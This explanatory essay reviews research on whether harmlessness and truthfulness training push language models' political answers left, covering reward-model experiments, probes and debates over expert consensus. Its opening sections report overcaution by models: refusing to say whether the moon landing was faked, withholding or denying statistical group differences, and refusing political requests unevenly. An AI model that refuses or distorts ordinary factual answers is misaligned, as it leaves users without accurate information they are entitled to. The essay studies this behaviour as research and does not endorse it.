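**Are vaccines safe?** Routine vaccines are safe for nearly everyone, and telling people so also prevents disease. Accuracy and harm avoidance both favour this answer, so it doesn't show which of them produced it. Harm avoidance could still affect the emphasis. In rare cases, some Covid vaccines cause heart inflammation, mostly in young men. A model trained to avoid putting people off vaccination might mention this last, while one trained to protect the particular user might mention it first.

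Caution can also stop a model from answering factual questions. Huang and colleagues trained a model on Anthropic's published principles, and it refused to answer when they asked whether the moon landing was faked. If a model treated questions about vaccines the same way, it would look less left-leaning, because it would withhold a correct answer that people tend to associate with the left.

Crime rates differ between groups, and questions about them are where a habit of avoiding harm seems most likely to change a model's factual answers. A model trained to avoid stereotypes might refuse to compare racial groups, or deny a difference that the statistics show. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect when they told models to be unbiased. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then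 answer that neither sex was. The effect was much larger on value questions than on factual ones, and it came from a prompt instruction given to models from 2024, so training might work differently.

Denying group differences can also help the right, however. It would suit the left on crime but the right on whether women are underrepresented in a well-paid job. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, on the value questions from the same benchmark. One asked whether there should be an effort to increase the number of Black or White Americans teaching in higher education. The benchmark counts "Black Americans" as correct because they are underrepresented. Zhang and colleagues argue that models often fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. Here that means answering that neither group needs such an effort,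 which is closer to the usual conservative position.

Caveats are harder to judge. A model might add that arrest figures depend partly on where the police patrol, which is true and useful. This caveat would be a sign of a political lean only if the model left out similar caveats when the figures supported left-wing views, for instance when comparing police shootings by race.

Honest answers about how a tax cut affects growth or government revenue aren't dangerous, so safety rules barely apply to them. A model that habitually looks for victims might still discuss the people who lose public services before it discusses investment. Graham and colleagues also tuned GPT-4.1 on economics answers designed to be balanced, and its answers on other topics moved somewhat to the right. Safety training isn't needed to explain this shift, because GPT-4.1 may have started to the left of balance, or dry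 economic language may have right-wing associations regardless of its content.

In all three cases, refusals and caveats create a lean only if they fall more heavily on one side, as they sometimes do. GPT-5.5, for example, treated Christianity and Islam unevenly in the test by Phan and colleagues. Models also differ greatly in how readily they refuse political requests. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), researchers removed the concept of politics from Llama 3.1 8B's internal representation of their prompts, and its refusal rate fell by nearly 50 percentage points. The rate for Olmo 7B fell much less. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) examined whether excessive safety refusals kept models from expressing some political views, and found no sign of this in an initial screening of the answers.

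### The experiment nobody has run

Finished models can't show whether safety rules bring a political lean with them, because companies usually train for several goals at once. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) points out that the same datasets often target helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, so it is hard to tell which of the three shifted a model's politics.

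A proper test would isolate the effect of harmlessness training. Researchers could take one base model, teach it to answer questions using examples with no safety or political content, and copy it. They would use comparisons between answers to train one copy to refuse clearly dangerous requests, such as those for bioweapon recipes. Because almost any tuning can move a political score, they would train the other copy on the same number of comparisons about something neutral, such as clear writing. Both copies would take a political test and a factual test in which wrong answers that favor the left are as tempting as those that favor the right.

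Suppose, with invented numbers, that the error asymmetry was +4 percentage points before this training, +5 in the copy trained on clear writing and +11 in the copy trained on refusals. Harmlessness training would then have added about 6 points more than training on clear writing did. Training a third copy on rules about hate speech would test whether the contested safety rules have more effect than the ones everybody accepts.

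No published study appears to have isolated the effect of safety rules on political lean. Huang and colleagues came closest by comparing two models that differed only in the written principles used to train them. One used Anthropic's principles, and the other used principles that American participants had broadly agreed on. The two sets shared about half their ideas, and the participants' set put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality.

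On survey questions, the public's rules did not measurably change how closely the model matched conservatives relative to liberals. The model with those rules matched every group 2 to 3 points less well, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. The two models scored almost the same on a general knowledge exam, 72.3% and 72.4%.

Replacing about half of a model's principles left its political profile much the same, which is some evidence that the details of a company's rules don't determine its model's politics. But Huang and colleagues trained both models to be harmless, so any lean that comes from harmlessness would appear in both. The exam scores don't show whether either model's mistakes favoured one political side.

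Another study came close to testing this question, but it started with harmful tuning instead of safety training. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) measured moral foundations in models before harmful tuning, after it, and again after training to undo the damage. The average score rose from −0.319 to 0.004, then fell most of the way back, to −0.238. Safety-related training can clearly move such scores, but they don't measure political positions or factual answers.

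An easier test is already possible because the Olmo models that Nguyen used are public. Anyone could ask the Instruct and Think versions political and factual questions at every training stage. If the left lean rose sharply at DPO in the Instruct model but didn't change in the Think model, it would match the pattern of the preference for harmless tasks, and the same preference data probably caused both. If the two models leaned left equally, the preference for harmless tasks couldn't be the main reason for the lean.

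## Does training for truthfulness move a model left?

Companies also train models to be truthful, and this might move them left even if safety training doesn't. The idea comes mainly from one experiment, which Suyash Fulay and colleagues at MIT described in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024). They trained models only on true and false statements about facts such as where the British Museum is, and most of the models then scored left-wing opinions above right-wing ones.

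### How the experiment worked

Fulay and colleagues studied reward models, which score answers in RLHF. Researchers build a reward model from a language model. They replace the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a single number, then adjust the model until the better answer in each training pair usually scores higher.

The trained model can score any text, including text on subjects it never trained on. Suppose it gives 1.3 to "Paid family leave should be mandated by law to support working parents" and 0.9 to "Paid family leave should be voluntary and determined by employers". The 0.4 difference measures how much it favors the left-leaning statement.

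The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write pairs like this in batches of 50, each pair on a single topic, and ended up with 13,855 pairs. They say they told the model to keep the two statements in each pair similar in style and length, but the prompt printed in their appendix doesn't include that instruction.

Two of the researchers read random samples of the statements and found none on the wrong side. They also had a small Google model, Gemma 2B, classify every statement. On average, it gave the left-leaning statements an 81% chance of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones only a 65% chance of being conservative. GPT-3.5 may therefore have written less typical statements for the right than for the left.

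Fulay and colleagues gave the pairs to three existing reward models that had learned from human preferences. They also trained 12 reward models from Pythia base models of three sizes, using four sets of true and false statements. The sets covered school science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions, and simple facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini. One false statement was that the Danube is the longest river in Africa. Before training, the researchers removed the political content they found in the sets.

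### What the scores showed

All three preference-trained models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, with a wider gap in the larger models. Eleven of the 12 truth-trained models also scored them higher, usually with a wider gap in the larger models. The lean in the preference-trained models could be a side effect of raters' tastes, as many people suspect, but the truth-trained models' training involved no ratings of taste.

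These 12 results are not independent. All the models started from Pythia, so they had the same pre-training text, and they all scored the same statements written by GPT-3.5. A quirk in the pre-training text or the statements could have affected every result.

The researchers used a regression to estimate the gap for each topic, adding a topic adjustment to a main effect. The main effect was −0.516 for the preference-trained models and −0.050 for the truth-trained ones. A negative gap means that left-leaning statements scored higher. For taxation, the preference-trained models had an adjustment of +0.641, so their gap was −0.516 + 0.641 = +0.125, meaning that right-leaning statements scored higher. The table gives the gaps for seven of the 15 topics.

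| Topic | Preference-trained models | Truth-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Minimum wage | −0.60 | −0.01 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Healthcare | −0.54 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The truth-trained models leaned furthest left on labour unions and furthest right on the death penalty. They showed almost no lean on the minimum wage. The smallest gaps may be noise, since the paper gives no margins of error for these sums.

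In a regression of this kind, each main effect is usually the gap for a single reference topic rather than an average over all topics. The distinction matters little here, because the averages of the 15 topic gaps are −0.67 and −0.04.

Reward scores have no common unit, so a gap ten times as large doesn't show that human preferences push a model left ten times as hard as truthfulness does. Doubling every score a reward model gives would double its gap without changing its preferences. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) therefore compares score margins only within a single model. The −0.516 figure also combines three models from different developers, so one model with an unusually wide range of scores could account for most of it.

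The effect on a chatbot would depend on how strongly its developer applied the scores. In the standard theory of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(β × gap), where β is the strength the developer chooses. With a gap of 0.05, the odds rise by about 5% if β is 1 and nearly triple if β is 20. The share of pairs in which each model scored the left-leaning statement higher would be a better comparison.

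Elle (2025) tested reward models differently in *Reward Model Perspectives* and didn't find a clear left lean. Elle gave survey questions to seven models, including UltraRM, one of the three that Fulay and colleagues tested, then turned the scores for the answer options into probabilities and compared them with Americans' answers. The models best matched Southerners with less formal education and poorly matched groups with more extreme political views. This suggests that the lean depends partly on the test, but it doesn't prove that the models are neutral, since spread-out answers can look moderate, as those of the early base models did.

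### Evidence from newer models

Pythia dates from 2023, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment with newer reward models. Two studies from 2026 tested related ideas, with different results.

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal numbers. They trained it on uncontroversial facts from Wikipedia, such as whether *2001: A Space Odyssey* is science fiction or a romantic comedy. They then applied it to 360 claims on 12 disputed topics, including climate change and election integrity. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe gave the typical liberal claim an 86% chance of being true.

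This resembles the MIT result, but many of the liberal claims may have been true. One of the conservative claims was that massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election, which courts and recounts did not support. The link between truth and the left also depended on the prompt. When Kozlowski and colleagues told the model to respond as a conservative Republican, the same probe gave the typical liberal claim a chance of being true well below 50%.

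The other study suggests that accurate training data doesn't always move a model left. Graham and colleagues tuned Gemma 3 12B, a chat model, on 100 scientifically accurate answers about food safety. Its answers on other subjects moved slightly right, by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. A copy tuned on pseudoscientific answers showed no reliable shift on that scale.

On a forced-choice test, though, the copy tuned on pseudoscience moved further right. It picked the left-leaning option 27% of the time, compared with 36% for the copy tuned on accurate answers and 39% for the original. Tuning on accurate answers moved the model slightly right on both tests, but the accurate copy was to the left of the pseudoscientific one only on the forced-choice test. Food safety is also a narrow subject, and tuning a chat model on written answers differs from training a reward model.

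### Why might training on facts favour the left?

Political content left in the data is the easiest explanation to check, and it is unlikely to account for the result. The researchers found that about 2% of the misconceptions set was political, and less than 1% of each of the others. The science set had 35 items about climate change, including one that attributed recent warming to human actions. A keyword search could have missed a few items, but the widest left gap was on labour unions, which would rarely come up in facts about science or geography.

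**Writing style** is a more serious possibility. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words such as "not", a model could learn to give both lower scores because of their wording. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple model that counted only single words and sequences of two or three words. Its political preferences resembled those of the full models on the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini but not on the other three sets, so style may explain the result for the GPT-4 and Gemini facts.

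But a language model can learn subtler patterns than three-word sequences. Many of the false statements in the Wikipedia set deny or restrict something, such as "Usain Bolt is incapable of competing in sports". In most of the nine political pairs shown in the paper, the right-leaning statement also opposes or limits what the left-leaning one supports. For example, one pair matches a call for affordable public transport with a call for investment in it to be "minimized". A model that had learned to treat denials as likely false might favor the left-leaning statement for that reason alone. Writing new pairs in which the right-leaning statement makes a proposal and the left-leaning one opposes it would test this.

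Associations learned in pre-training could also produce the lean. Suppose that encyclopedias, journals and large newspapers contain fewer errors than most web pages and use more left-coded language. A base model would learn that accuracy and left-coded language go together. Training it to prefer true statements might then teach it to prefer anything that resembles those sources, including their politics. Truthfulness training could strengthen such an association, according to Communications of the ACM.

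Some indirect evidence supports this. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that base models and their tuned versions represent the difference between true and false statements in almost the same way, so post-training seems to reuse a distinction the model already has. Reward models also keep other values from pre-training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preferences. When they scored answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma rated versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama rated versions of "Freedom" highest. In the paper's own experiments, removing most of such a difference between Gemma and Llama took roughly 100,000 comparisons. The set of simple facts in the MIT experiment had only about 2,000 pairs, far too few to erase what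 Pythia had already learned.

Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every training dataset they examined. A base model could therefore already lean left, and some of the lean in the truth-trained models may predate their truthfulness training.

However, post-training can change which other cues a model associates with truth. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) asked models to check claims and varied the job of the person who posted them. In OLMo-2 32B, a lower-status job made the base model slightly more likely to answer "true", but after SFT it made the model slightly more likely to answer "false". The effect was under one percentage point and appeared with only one of the training recipes tested. Still, post-training could similarly create a link between truth and politics that the base model lacked.

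Fulay and colleagues could have tested whether learning to recognise truth caused the lean by also training models to prefer the false statements. If it did, those models should lean right. If they also leaned left, the cause would be something else, such as the base model or the wording of the political statements.

### Could the left simply be right more often?

The **accuracy** explanation is that a model trained for truthfulness favours the left-leaning statement in a pair because that statement is more often the better supported one. This is plausible for climate change. It would also explain why larger models leaned further left, since they learn more facts, but they also learn more of the associations in their training text, which could have the same effect.

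Accuracy can't explain a preference between statements of value. Evidence can show how paid leave affects children's health or employers' costs, but not whether the law should require it. "The law should require paid leave" and "The law should not require paid leave" aren't true or false in the way that a statement of fact is, so a model that has learned only to recognise truth has no reason to prefer either.

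A reward model has to give every statement a score. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a related point about probes. A model may treat contested claims, or claims too vague to judge, as neither true nor false, but a probe with only two categories must label them one or the other.

Most of the political pairs seem to be about values. Only one of the nine pairs the paper prints comes close to opposing two factual claims. It pairs the claim that investing in clean energy creates jobs with the claim that subsidies for it distort the market and waste money. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether truthfulness training moves factual answers left. A better test would use only factual pairs, with the evidence favouring the right-leaning claim in half of them.

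### Is expert consensus a fair standard?

Even a purely factual test needs an answer key, and the people who write the test would probably take the answers from experts. Defenders of this standard say that a model that agrees with the experts is following the best evidence, whichever party benefits.

Their best example is the cause of global warming. Scientists agree that humans are responsible, and several independent kinds of evidence support that conclusion. The upper atmosphere has cooled while the surface has warmed, which greenhouse gases would cause and a brighter sun would not. Even the satellite record kept by two well-known critics of mainstream climate forecasts shows warming. Experts also reach conclusions that the left has often resisted, such as that nuclear power causes far fewer deaths than coal for the same amount of electricity, which would be surprising if expert opinion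 were just left-wing opinion.

Critics reply that American academics and journalists are well to the left of the public, and that this affects what they study, publish and call settled. A model trained on their work, or on facts checked against it, would learn their slant as fact.

The origin of Covid-19 is a strong example for the critics. It was still an open question when many news outlets treated a laboratory leak as a debunked right-wing claim. In February 2020, a group of scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin, and for several months Facebook removed posts saying the virus was man-made. By early 2025, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the CIA all favoured a laboratory-related origin, with low or moderate confidence, while other US agencies still leaned towards a natural one. A truthfulness dataset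 made in 2020 might have marked the laboratory theory as false, and a model trained on it would have learned to reject a claim associated with the right that the evidence hadn't ruled out.

Both examples are sound, but they differ in how the experts reached their view. Climate scientists had decades of measurements that rivals could check. In early 2020, scientists had little direct evidence about the origin of the virus, and the claim's association with President Trump made it harder to discuss calmly. Consensus is therefore a good standard when experts have tested a claim in several independent ways, but a poor one when they have mostly repeated each other.

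Questions on which experts support a right-coded answer could show whether a model follows the evidence or has absorbed the politics of its sources. If it follows the evidence, it should accept that rent control reduces the supply of rental housing as readily as it accepts human-caused warming, and if it has absorbed its sources' politics, it should accept the rent control claim less readily. The MIT pairs can't be used for this test because nobody marked which statements experts would accept.

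### A lean that nobody chose

Truthfulness training is part of post-training, so if it moves a model left, post-training is a cause of the lean. A company that rewards correct answers about rivers and planets hasn't made a political choice, but comparing its model before and after tuning would then show a shift that looks the same as a deliberate one. Nearly every developer wants accurate answers, so truthfulness training could also help explain why rival companies' models lean the same way.

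Pre-training may also have contributed to the lean. If Pythia already associated reliable text with left-coded views, then truthfulness training brought out the lean, but the pre-training text determined its direction. The same training might have moved a base model with different associations to the right.

How a company should respond to such a lean depends on the kind of question. If a model prefers mandatory paid leave to voluntary leave, accuracy doesn't justify that preference, and the company could remove it without making the model wrong about anything. Changing the model's answers on the cause of global warming to remove a lean would make the model wrong.

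Fulay and colleagues did not use their reward models to train a chatbot, so it isn't known how much of this lean would reach a chatbot's answers. Commercial developers reward many things besides truthfulness, and these could strengthen the lean or cancel it out.
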